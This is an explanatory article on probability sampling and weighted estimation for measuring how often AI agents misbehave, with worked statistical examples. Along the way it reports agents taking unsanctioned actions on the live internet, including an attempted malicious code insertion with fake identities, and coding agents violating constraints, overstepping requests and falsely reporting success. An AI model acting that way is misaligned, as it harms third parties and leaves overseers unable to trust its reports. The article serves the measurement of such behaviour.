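# Probability sampling and population estimation for evaluating AI agent behaviour

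## What is being estimated, and why the way runs are selected matters

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself. It calls tools such as a terminal, a code editor or a web browser, reads the results and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and each run leaves a log of messages, tool calls and results. To find out how often agents succeed, break rules or do things nobody asked for, someone has to read and grade these logs. Hardly anyone can grade them all. A busy service produces more runs than its staff could read, and even a fixed test is expensive. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, cite $9,337 in API fees for putting one model through HELM, a large benchmark suite.

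Evaluators therefore grade some runs and use the grades to estimate a number for the rest. Statisticians have studied this problem, called survey sampling, for over a century, and most of their theory applies to agents with little change, with runs replacing households and grades replacing answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares a good sample to a spoonful of soup, which is enough to judge a pot of any size as long as the cook has stirred it. Random selection does for logged runs what stirring does for soup. Most errors in estimates of agent behaviour come from not selecting runs at random, or from not saying clearly which population of runs the sample was drawn from.

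### Population, frame, unit and behaviour

The population is the full set of runs that a claim covers. To define it, the evaluator has to name the dates, model versions, tasks and environments, where an environment is the tools, permissions, network access, standing instructions and safeguards with which the agent runs. One example is "all runs of version 2 on paying customers' code in September". "The agent's behaviour" doesn't define a population because it doesn't specify which runs would have to be read to check the claim.

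The sampling frame is the list from which the evaluator draws runs, and it can be smaller than the population. Some runs crash before they write a log, and some customers forbid the provider from keeping their data. Runs outside the frame cannot be selected, however carefully the evaluator samples from it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) provides an example of random selection from a narrow frame. The researchers wanted real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a reference for how realistic their tests looked. Four research fellows donated about 3,000 transcripts. The researchers kept those with more than five turns, removed those of sub-agents (helpers that a main agent starts) and those above 70,000 tokens, and drew 20 of the rest uniformly at random. Short sessions and other people's sessions had no chance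 of selection. This was a sensible way to get realistic examples, but an estimate from the same 20 transcripts of how often Claude Code makes a certain mistake would apply only to the longer sessions of those four people.

The same logs also give different rates depending on whether an evaluator counts runs, single actions within a run, user turns or whole conversations. The *Incident Report* published in August 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, provides an example. It covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, but AISI's investigators catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project using fake identities.

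At least one unsanctioned action occurred in 8.2% of runs, and there were 0.16 such actions per run. The first figure is useful for estimating how many runs need an investigation, and the second for estimating the total number of unsanctioned actions. The second depends more on how the behaviour is defined, because somebody has to decide where one action ends and the next begins. AISI notes that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained line of activity. A stricter cataloguer might have merged several of them without changing the count of 10 runs.

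The population matters at least as much here. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. It follows that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. AISI would have got a different overall percentage from the same agents if it had split the runs between them differently. All the runs also had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. The rate describes runs under those conditions, whichever unit is used.

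### Inclusion probabilities

Once the population is fixed, the central quantity is each run's chance of entering the sample. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) gives the standard definition. A sampling design assigns a probability P(s) to every possible sample s. The inclusion probability of run i, written πᵢ, is the sum of P(s) over all samples that contain run i. If two runs are drawn at random from four, there are six possible pairs, each with probability 1/6. Each run belongs to three of these pairs, so its inclusion probability is 1/2.

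In a probability sample, every run in the population has a known, nonzero inclusion probability (π), though these probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of 1,000 runs, and a reviewer grades all 40 plus a random 60 of the other 960. Flagged runs have π = 1 and unflagged runs have π = 1/16. Flagged runs are overrepresented, but this is still a probability sample, because the reviewer can weight each graded run by 1/π to get an estimate for all 1,000. Grading only the flagged runs would not produce a probability sample, because the other 960 would have π = 0. Neither would grading whatever runs colleagues happened to forward, because π would be unknown for every run.

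Knowing these probabilities makes design-based inference possible. This approach treats the outcome of every run in the population as fixed, whether or not it is known, and treats only the draw as random. Kawano and colleagues explain that the error margin then describes repeated draws from the same population, with a valid 95% interval containing the true mean 95% of the time. The evaluator needs no theory of how agents come to misbehave. They also point out that this interpretation still holds when the system and its users change, because it refers to a definite set of units rather than a hypothetical larger source of them.

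"How often does this agent break rules?" can refer to the runs that happened in September, which have one true rate. It can also refer to the process that produced them, meaning the agent, its environment and the stream of tasks, which would yield somewhat different runs if September happened again. Design-based inference answers only the first question. To answer the second, we must also assume, at a minimum, that past runs are typical of what the process produces and that the process stays the same.

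AISI's investigators reviewed the full set of runs, so "10 of 122" has no sampling error as a description of those runs, though the investigators may have missed something, which is a different kind of error. If the 122 runs were independent draws from one process, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate would be roughly 4.5% to 14.4%. But the runs came from seven models, some had faulty prompts, and some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them on GitHub, so it is hard to say what single process the interval would describe. AISI does not claim to have estimated such a rate, and says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

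### How selection distorts an estimate

Kawano and colleagues observe that interactions in deployed systems often reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. Suppose a service handles 100,000 runs in a month, the agent breaks a rule in 1,000 of them, and users complain about 30% of the bad runs and 0.5% of the good ones. Reviewers who read only the runs with complaints see 300 bad runs and 495 good ones, so they find rule-breaking in 38% of what they read, against a true rate of 1%. A second month like the first would double the number of complaints but leave the share at 38%. Opt-in data can instead understate the rate if users whose agents behaved well are more likely to share their logs.

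Meng put this kind of error into an exact formula. Let N be the number of runs in the population, n the number in the sample and f = n/N the fraction sampled. Let y be the outcome of a run, say 1 if the agent broke a rule and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 for runs in the sample and 0 for the rest. The sample mean is then the population average of R × y divided by the population average of R, which is f. Subtract the population mean of y, and what remains is the covariance of R and y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R, which takes only the values 0 and 1, is √(f(1−f)). So:

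sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not, provided the recorded outcomes are correct. In the complaint example ρ is about 0.33, which is very large, but much smaller values also make the estimate less accurate.

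Under simple random sampling, in which every set of n runs is equally likely, ρ is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√(N−1) in any one draw. As the population grows, this decrease in ρ cancels the growth of the square-root term, so the accuracy of a random sample depends on n and hardly at all on N. When runs come from complaints or volunteers, ρ need not shrink as N grows. The error, in units of the standard error of a random sample of the same size, is then ρ√(N−1), which for a given ρ increases with the size of the population.

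Meng also expresses this error as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It is approximately f/(1−f) × 1/ρ². With a correlation of 0.05 and data on half of the population, it is 400, even if that half is 115 million people. His real example is a survey before the 2016 US presidential election, from which he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's vote and voting for Donald Trump. At that value, self-reports from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, have the same mean squared error as a simple random sample of about 400. The usual confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it narrows around the wrong value as n grows. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

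Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found the same thing when they compared surveys of first-dose COVID-19 vaccination with official counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, while an online panel with about 1,000 responses per wave was off by 4.2 points. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10, meaning that a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people would be expected to give an equally accurate estimate.

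The organisers of the American Facebook survey drew their invitations at random, but only from active Facebook users, so nobody else could be selected. Only some of those invited replied. Their sample was short of people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and their weighting did not adjust for education. An agent evaluation team that samples at random from whichever logs it happens to hold is in much the same position. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar problem in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, against 14% for one with 2,700.

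An analyst cannot measure ρ from the sample and subtract the error, because every run in the sample has R = 1 and so gives no direct information about how selection relates to the outcome. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ because health authorities had counted the vaccinations, and Meng could because the election result was known. There is seldom a comparable count for agent misbehaviour. An analyst can model the selection instead, but Kawano and colleagues stress that the labelled data cannot confirm the model's assumptions. Meng suggests a more modest approach: take plausible values of ρ from similar data and see how far the estimate moves, which at least shows readers how fragile it is.

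### A demonstration with ratings of AI responses

Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of selection using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants talked with 21 language models and rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 100. They treated the 68,371 rated responses as the population, so they could compare estimates with the true averages. They split the responses into 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type.

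PRISM participants see several responses at a time and choose one to continue with. They rate the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. The authors used this gap to build biased samples, in which a chosen response was included at 0.54 times the rate of a rejected one. When the sample was 5% of the population, the correlation between being sampled and rating had a magnitude of 0.029. They drew 100 such samples at each sample size and estimated each group's mean as if every response had been equally likely to be sampled. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean much less than 95% of the time.

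Meng's formula shows how a correlation of 0.029 can do this. At f = 0.05, √((1−f)/f) is √19, or about 4.36, so the bias is 0.029 × 4.36 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations of the ratings. The sample holds about 3,400 labels, but its effective size is (0.05/0.95)/0.029², or about 63, so more than 98% of the labelling effort adds no accuracy. This calculation is for one overall mean, whereas Kawano and colleagues average their results over the 63 groups, so it only illustrates the scale of the loss.

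The same arithmetic explains why more data made the intervals worse. At the 5% budget, a typical group has about 54 labels and a standard error near 0.14 standard deviations. This is roughly as large as the bias, and many intervals therefore still contain the true value. With four times the labels, the standard error falls by at least half, but the bias doesn't change because chosen responses still enter the sample at 0.54 times the rate of the others. The narrower intervals therefore miss the true value.

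Adding an automatic grader does not by itself correct for selection. Prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with machine predictions for every unit, also fails here if the analyst ignores the selection, because the sample gives a skewed picture of the machine's errors. In a separate part of the study, a language model predicted each participant's rating. Its predictions differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' own ratings differed by about 28, so the predictions captured little of the difference that drove the selection.

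The selection in this experiment was mild. Kawano and colleagues compare the resulting bias to that of a typical online opt-in panel, and a complaint queue is likely to be far more biased. Because they set the inclusion probabilities themselves, they could also have corrected the bias by weighting, which users of a complaint queue cannot do.

A better reason to depart from random selection is to choose more informative questions. Some benchmark researchers use a statistical model fitted to the results of earlier AI systems to pick a small set of such questions and predict the full score from them. Kawano and colleagues report that Zhang and co-authors (2025) found that none of these methods consistently beats the plain average of a random subset when the system under test is more accurate than the systems used to fit the model. Newly released systems often are more accurate than those earlier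 ones.

### What large opt-in collections are good for

The largest public collections of real agent logs come from volunteers. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents, from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had exported 14,789 of these as chat histories with the tool SpecStory and left them in public GitHub repositories. The other 5,785 came from developers who had opted into public logging through the service Entire.io. The researchers looked for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A language model extracted candidate episodes, and a second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human annotators judged 93% of a random sample of these to be genuine.

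In one such study, violations of an explicit constraint from the developer appear in 38% of the episodes, and in 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust. Both figures are shares of episodes, so neither gives the share of sessions that went wrong. The choice of unit also affects comparisons. Agents inside code editors had more than twice the misalignment rate per user turn of command-line agents (0.132 against 0.051), but command-line sessions had more turns (a median of five against three), so the gap per session would be different.

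Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean towards early adopters and underrepresent weaker agents, private projects and work inside organisations. Developers also fix many errors silently, by editing the code themselves, and the logs don't record those errors as misalignment. A violated instruction tends to provoke a written complaint, while a small coding mistake often does not, so the 38% may overstate the share of all errors that are constraint violations. The mix of sessions also changed over time, with command-line use concentrated in the later months. When Tang and colleagues re-estimated their main trends separately for each kind of session, the trends ran in the same directions. That check addresses one known imbalance but not the unknown ones, and they call the dataset a snapshot of a fast-changing practice.

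Tang and colleagues mainly used the data to find out what kinds of failure occur, and none of this counts against that use. They identified seven kinds, including false reports of success and actions beyond what the developer had asked for, and revised the list over three rounds until it needed no further changes. A skewed sample can even be better for this purpose. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deliberately looking at runs that hit token limits or tool errors, and at successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. A reader will probably learn more about how an agent fails from 50 such logs than from 50 random ones, most of which may be uneventful.

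One clear case is enough to show that a behaviour can happen, which is the basis for AISI's conclusion that the behaviour in its runs is "possible, sustained, and new". Estimating how often a behaviour happens also requires runs in which it doesn't, and each run must have a known chance of being selected. Evaluators can use complaints, flags and volunteered logs to decide what to look for and refine its definition. A grader can then apply that definition to a probability sample and count the cases.

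## Weighting each sampled run by its inclusion probability

When runs have different chances of selection, the share of bad runs in a probability sample does not estimate their share in the population. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs in a month and a monitor flags 2,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers grade a random 1,000 of the flagged runs and find that the agent broke a rule in 300. They also grade a random 980 of the 98,000 unflagged runs and find 5 more cases. The raw share is 305 out of 1,980, or 15.4%, but it is that high mostly because about half of the sample came from the 2% of runs that were flagged.

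Weighting each graded run by 1/π, where π is its inclusion probability, corrects for sampling flagged runs at a higher rate than unflagged ones. Flagged runs had π = 1/2 and unflagged runs had π = 1/100, so their weights are 2 and 100. Reviewers found 300 bad runs in the flagged sample and 5 in the unflagged sample, so the estimated total is 300 × 2 + 5 × 100 = 1,100, or 1.1% of the month's runs. By this estimate, the monitor missed almost half of the bad runs.

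### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this calculation in 1952. As in Meng's formula, yₖ is the outcome of run k (1 for a broken rule, 0 otherwise) and Rₖ is 1 if the run is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The estimate of the population total T is

T̂ = sum of yₖ/πₖ over the sample = sum of Rₖ × yₖ/πₖ over the population

The two sums are equal because Rₖ is zero for every run outside the sample. In design-based inference Rₖ is the only random quantity in the formula, and its expected value is the inclusion probability πₖ. Therefore

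E(T̂) = sum of πₖ × yₖ/πₖ = sum of yₖ = T

The probabilities cancel, which completes the proof. Dividing T̂ by N, the number of runs in the population, gives an unbiased estimate of the mean. The proof also holds when y is a cost in dollars or a count of unsanctioned actions, and it doesn't require runs to be selected independently. It requires only that every πₖ is above zero, as Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) explain in their review *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*.

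"Unbiased" here describes the estimate's average over all the samples the design could have produced. The estimate from any one sample can still be far from the truth, which is the reason for most objections to the method.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A common variant, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

Hájek estimate of the mean = (sum of yₖ/πₖ) / (sum of 1/πₖ), both over the sample

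In the worked example the weights add up to 1,000 × 2 + 980 × 100 = 100,000, which is exactly N, so the two estimates agree. They differ when the sample size is left to chance. Suppose that software had decided on each run separately, including a flagged run with probability 1/2 and an unflagged one with probability 1/100. The number of unflagged runs in the sample would typically be about 31 above or below 980, and each extra run would add 100 to the sum of the weights. With 31 extra runs, the weights would add up to about 103,100, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of good runs would usually be too high. In more than a third of samples drawn this way, the estimate would exceed 100,000, the size of the whole population. Dividing by the sum of the weights largely removes this error.

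The ratio form has a small bias, because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, follow a standard textbook by Särndal and co-authors in recommending it for most purposes. It has the lower variance when outcomes lie close to their mean, when the sample size varies, or when units with large outcomes have small inclusion probabilities. It is also the only one of the two that can be used when N is unknown.

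Many evaluation metrics are ratios of this kind. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot money laundering in a synthetic dataset of about a million transactions, of which 0.12% are illicit. One prompt per transaction would have been too expensive, so the researchers kept all 1,251 illicit transactions, sampled twice as many legitimate ones with known probabilities, and weighted the results. Precision, the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, is then one weighted total divided by another. A detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.123% on the full test set, but 33.3% on the reduced set without weights. The seven models' weighted precision was between 0.94 and 1.03 times that of flagging everything, so they could hardly tell illicit transactions from legitimate ones. Without weights, their precision was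 between 31.6% and 34.1%, which might be mistaken for modest skill.

### The standard error

T̂ is a sum of random terms, so its variance (the square of its standard error) is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of terms:

Var(T̂) = sum over all k and l of (πₖₗ − πₖπₗ) × (yₖ/πₖ) × (yₗ/πₗ)

Here πₖₗ is the joint inclusion probability, the chance that runs k and l both enter the sample, and πₖₖ is πₖ. Weighting by the individual probabilities is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but its spread also depends on how likely each pair of runs is to enter the sample together.

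If the software selects each run independently, πₖₗ = πₖπₗ for every pair of different runs and those terms disappear. The variance is then the sum of yₖ²(1 − πₖ)/πₖ over the population. Reviewers can estimate it by adding up yₖ²(1 − πₖ)/πₖ² over the sample. In the worked example, each bad flagged run contributes 2 and each bad unflagged run contributes 9,900, for a total of 600 + 49,500 = 50,100. The square root is about 224 runs.

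The reviewers in the example actually used stratified random sampling, in which the number of runs drawn from each group is fixed in advance. Once one unflagged run has taken one of the 980 places, slightly fewer remain for the others. The joint probability for two unflagged runs is therefore (980 × 979)/(98,000 × 97,999), about 0.1% less than the product of their separate probabilities. Putting these values into the general formula gives

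Var(T̂) = sum over strata of N_h² × (1 − n_h/N_h) × S_h²/n_h

where N_h is the number of runs in stratum h, n_h the number graded, and S_h² the variance of the outcomes within the stratum, which reviewers estimate from the sample. The flagged runs contribute about 420 and the unflagged runs about 49,300. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 223 runs, which is 0.22 percentage points. More than 99% of the variance comes from the unflagged runs, where one more or one fewer bad run among the 980 would change the estimate by 100. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.66% to 1.54%, though the normal approximation behind it is rough with only five cases in the stratum that matters most.

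Fixing the sample sizes barely changed the standard error for bad runs but greatly reduced it for good runs. Under independent selection, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of good runs has a standard error of about 3,100. Under stratified sampling it is 223, the same as for bad runs, because the two estimates must add up to 100,000. Each run's inclusion probability is the same under both designs, and the reviewers could have obtained exactly the same grades. The whole difference comes from the joint inclusion probabilities, which are about 0.1% lower under stratified sampling for almost five billion pairs of runs. An analyst who has the grades and weights but doesn't know how the runs were drawn therefore can't calculate the right standard error. A record of the strata and how many runs came from each is enough to calculate the joint probabilities, so in practice nobody stores billions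 of them.

Some designs don't allow an unbiased estimate of the variance. In systematic sampling, reviewers might pick a random starting point in the log and then take every hundredth run. Each run has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so T̂ is still unbiased, but two neighbouring runs can never be sampled together. Dagdoug and Haziza show that the usual variance estimator is unbiased only if every pair of runs has a positive probability of being sampled together. If a customer's scheduled job happened to produce every hundredth run, the sample would contain either all of that job's runs or none, and the reviewers couldn't tell from one sample how much the estimate depends on the starting point.

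### Kish's effective sample size

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate it. The American statistician Leslie Kish proposed a quick measure of this loss, which needs only the weights w = 1/π:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

In the example, the weights sum to 100,000 and their squares sum to 1,000 × 4 + 980 × 10,000 = 9,804,000. The effective sample size is about 1,020, which suggests that unequal weighting has lost the precision of almost half of the 1,980 reviews. Kish's measure covers only this loss of precision, while Meng's effective sample size also counts the error from biased selection.

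Kish's formula greatly overstates the loss of precision for this design. The 1,980 reviews gave a standard error of 0.22 points, which a simple random sample would need about 2,140 runs to match. The formula rests on the assumption that outcomes are uncorrelated and equally variable, whatever their weights. But 30% of flagged runs have bad outcomes, compared with 0.5% of unflagged runs, so the estimated variances are 0.21 and 0.005. The large weights belong to the unflagged runs, whose outcomes are nearly all the same, so they increase the standard error less than the formula implies.

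If the monitor had been useless, with 1.1% of runs bad in both groups, the standard error would have been about 0.32 points and Kish's figure of 1,020 would have been correct. This makes the measure useful for a sample that has to serve several purposes. Reviewers might use the same 1,980 runs to estimate how often the agent writes in Python, which probably has little to do with the flag, and 1,020 would then be a fair guide. For rule-breaking, they should use the variance formula for the actual design. (A different split of the reviews between flagged and unflagged runs would improve the estimate further, which is a matter for the section on stratification.)

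### Runs with no chance of selection

If some runs have π = 0, their terms disappear from the sum in the proof above, and T̂ estimates the total for only the other runs. Reviewers who graded only flagged runs would have estimated 600 bad runs, a reasonable estimate of a lower bound on the month's total but not of the total.

An audit of a coding benchmark shows how this happens in practice. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and hidden tests decide whether a model's fix is correct. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

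The audited tasks had an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 362 had an inclusion probability of 0. If the engineers' judgements are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (about 16%) are flawed. The audit alone can't rule out any higher figure up to 444 tasks (89%), which would be the total if all 362 unaudited tasks were flawed too. That is very unlikely, but the reasons for thinking so come from outside the audit. The minimum of 16% is still enough to rule out an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, unless the two organisations meant different things by a flawed task.

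The other 362 tasks may also be flawed, even though models usually solve them, because a model can pass a flawed task. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible to solve. In one of these, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which suggests that it had seen them in training. Selecting tasks by failure also favours flaws that make good solutions fail. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded implementation details that a correct solution need not have, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. Tests that are too lenient let bad solutions pass, so tasks with that flaw would tend to end up among the 362.

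With a small random sample of the remaining tasks, the engineers could have estimated the total number of flawed tasks instead of only a lower bound. Suppose they had also reviewed 36 of the 362 at random and found 3 flawed. Each sampled task would have represented about 10 tasks, so the estimate for the benchmark would have been 82 + 30 = 112 flawed tasks, or 22%. They could also have calculated a standard error for this estimate.

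OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the 731 public tasks in a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has the same gap. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and only these received a deeper review. Human engineers judged 249 of them broken (34% of the benchmark), while AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken (27%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken, which assumes that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound. The filter examined the instructions and tests as well as the models' attempts, so it probably missed fewer broken tasks than selecting by failure alone would have, but the number it missed is unknown. In the worked example, only 0.5% of unflagged runs were bad, but they made up 45% of all bad runs.

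### Basu's elephants

The best-known objection to inverse-probability weights is a story that the statistician Basu told in *The Circus Example* (1971). A circus owner wants a rough estimate of the total weight of his 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. Three years ago an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample, so they agree to select Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. They draw Sambo, and the owner wants to multiply his weight by 50, but the statistician tells him that the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

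If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate for the herd is about 4 tonnes with probability 99% and 19,600 tonnes with probability 1%. The expected value of the estimate is exactly 200 tonnes, the true total, but neither possible estimate is close to it.

The same problem can arise in an agent evaluation. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example trusted the monitor so much that they graded only 20 of the 98,000 unflagged runs, giving each a weight of 4,900. If 500 of the unflagged runs are bad, the reviewers would find none of them about 90% of the time and estimate that around 0.6% of all runs are bad. Otherwise they would find at least one and estimate 5.5% or more. Both estimates are far from the true rate of 1.1%, even though the estimator is unbiased.

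Hájek replied by proposing a ratio. Whatever the selection probabilities, his estimate of the mean from a single elephant is that elephant's weight, so the estimated total is 50 times that weight, as the owner wanted. Datta and Polson describe a better version that uses the old records, which Hájek proposed in his 1971 discussion of Basu's essay. If Jumbo weighed 6 tonnes three years ago and weighs 6.3 now, he has grown by 5%, and the estimate is the herd's old total plus 5%. This works well as long as the elephants grow at similar rates. However, the ratio form wouldn't help the reviewers who graded 20 unflagged runs, because their weights already add up to 100,000.

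Their problem is a poor choice of probabilities, and so is the circus's. For samples of fixed size, Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less!*, give the variance in a form due to Yates and Grundy, which makes this clear:

Var(T̂) = sum over pairs k < l of (yₖ/πₖ − yₗ/πₗ)² × (πₖπₗ − πₖₗ)

The estimate has zero variance if the inclusion probabilities are exactly proportional to the outcomes. The circus instead assigned probabilities that differed by a factor of almost 5,000 to elephants of similar weight. If it had made the probabilities proportional to the elephants' old weights, any elephant would have given a good estimate. Nobody knows the outcomes beforehand, but Davy and colleagues point out that an easily obtained measure correlated with them is enough. In a synthetic test where 0.9% of the units contributed 93% of the total, sampling guided by such a measure reduced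 the variance by a factor of up to 121 compared with uniform sampling. For agent runs, a monitor's risk score can serve as this measure, provided that even the runs with the lowest scores keep a reasonable chance of selection. Otherwise, a single bad run that the monitor missed could enter the sample with an enormous weight.

Basu's story also supports the more radical conclusion that the analyst shouldn't base the estimate on selection probabilities at all. The owner's plan relies on a model of the herd in which Sambo's weight is close to the average. Model-based inference treats the outcomes themselves as random, fits a model to the sampled ones and predicts the rest. When the model is good, this can be much more precise than weighting. Datta and Polson simulated 1,000 groups whose success rates varied independently of their selection probabilities, which were between 0.01 and 0.99. Li's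 Bayesian estimator had about half the mean squared error of Hájek's, while the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's was three to eight times as large as Li's.

Li's estimator, however, is essentially the unweighted share of successes in the sample. Datta and Polson show that it is biased when selection is related to the outcome, and that the bias doesn't disappear as the sample grows. In the worked example it would give 15.4%, the same misleading figure as the raw share. To avoid this, the model has to include whatever drove the selection. A model with separate rates for flagged and unflagged runs predicts 30% of 2,000 plus 0.51% of 98,000, or 1,100 bad runs, which matches the weighted estimate. Such a model is easy to build with two groups but hard to build when selection depends on many variables, while the weighted estimator stays as simple as before. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022)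 makes this point about a well-known problem with many variables, where the classical estimator is straightforward and a good Bayesian one is harder to find. The case for a model is stronger where weights can't help, as with runs that had no chance of selection.

Dagdoug and Haziza describe the difference estimator, which uses a model without relying on it to be right. It adds up the model's predictions for the whole population, then adds the weighted sum of the prediction errors in the sample. With a fixed prediction rule, it is unbiased however poor the predictions are, and good predictions reduce its variance because only the errors are multiplied by sampling weights. It still needs sensible inclusion probabilities. If the circus used the elephants' old weights as predictions, with an old total of 200 tonnes, and drew Jumbo, it would multiply his gain of 0.3 tonnes by his sampling weight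 of 4,900. Adding the result to the old total would give an estimate of 1,670 tonnes, compared with 30,870 tonnes from the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

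## Drawing runs from logs and recording their probabilities

The analyst can weight runs by 1/π only if they know π for every graded run. In a deployed service, π depends on the software that decides which logs to keep, which engineers often set up long before anyone plans to estimate anything. The common selection methods all give usable probabilities, but making sure those probabilities reach the analyst with the logs is harder.

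### Comparing a random number with a threshold

The simplest method gives each run a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the run if the number is below a chosen rate p. The run's inclusion probability is then p, which can differ between runs. This is the independent selection described in the previous section, usually called Poisson sampling (*Probability Sampling Designs*, 2016). The software can decide as soon as a run starts, without remembering earlier runs, but the sample size varies.

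Many logging systems replace the random number with a hash, a function that turns an identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. pkg.go.dev's *Probabilistic Sampling Processor* (2026) describes a tool that does this for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The tool hashes an identifier together with a seed (a number the operator chooses) and compares the result with a threshold. Separate machines with the same seed and sampling rate will then all keep or all drop a given run, without communicating. An auditor with the full list of identifiers and the seed can also repeat the selection and check that nobody removed an unfavourable run.

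The hashed identifier determines which runs enter the sample together. The documentation on pkg.go.dev describes a service running as 100 copies, whose operator hashes each copy's name and samples at 10%. The tool then keeps all the records from about 10 copies and none from the rest. Each record still has π = 10%, but two records from the same copy enter together with a probability of 10%, instead of the 1% they would have under independent selection. Hashing a customer's identifier would likewise keep or drop all of that customer's agent runs together. The weights would be right, but a standard error that assumed independent selection would usually be too small.

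### Keeping a fixed number of runs

Reviewers can usually read a fixed number of runs, say 1,000 a day, but nobody knows in advance how many runs there will be. Reservoir sampling solves this problem by storing the first n runs and updating the sample as more arrive. After that, when the kth run arrives, the software keeps it with probability n/k. If it keeps the new run, it discards one of the n stored runs at random.

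Every run has the same chance of being in the final sample, however early or late it arrives. Run k enters with probability n/k. A later run j enters with probability n/j and then replaces run k with probability 1/n, so run k survives the arrival of run j with probability 1 − 1/j, or (j−1)/j. If the day ends after N runs, the chance of surviving all later arrivals is

k/(k+1) × (k+1)/(k+2) × … × (N−1)/N = k/N

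and the inclusion probability is n/k × k/N = n/N. (The first n runs enter with certainty and survive with probability n/N, which gives the same result.) Davy and colleagues note that pairs of runs also have the same joint probabilities as in simple random sampling, so the usual standard error applies. However, π depends on N, which is unknown until the day is over. The software therefore has to count the runs it discards as well as those it keeps, and save the final count.

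### Weighted reservoir sampling

A reservoir can also favour runs that are likely to be informative. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, does this every day with content that may break its rules. Each item has a weight w, which at Pinterest depends on its views and an automatic risk score. The software draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates the key −log(U)/w, and keeps the m items with the smallest keys. It also stores the cutoff τ, the m-th smallest key.

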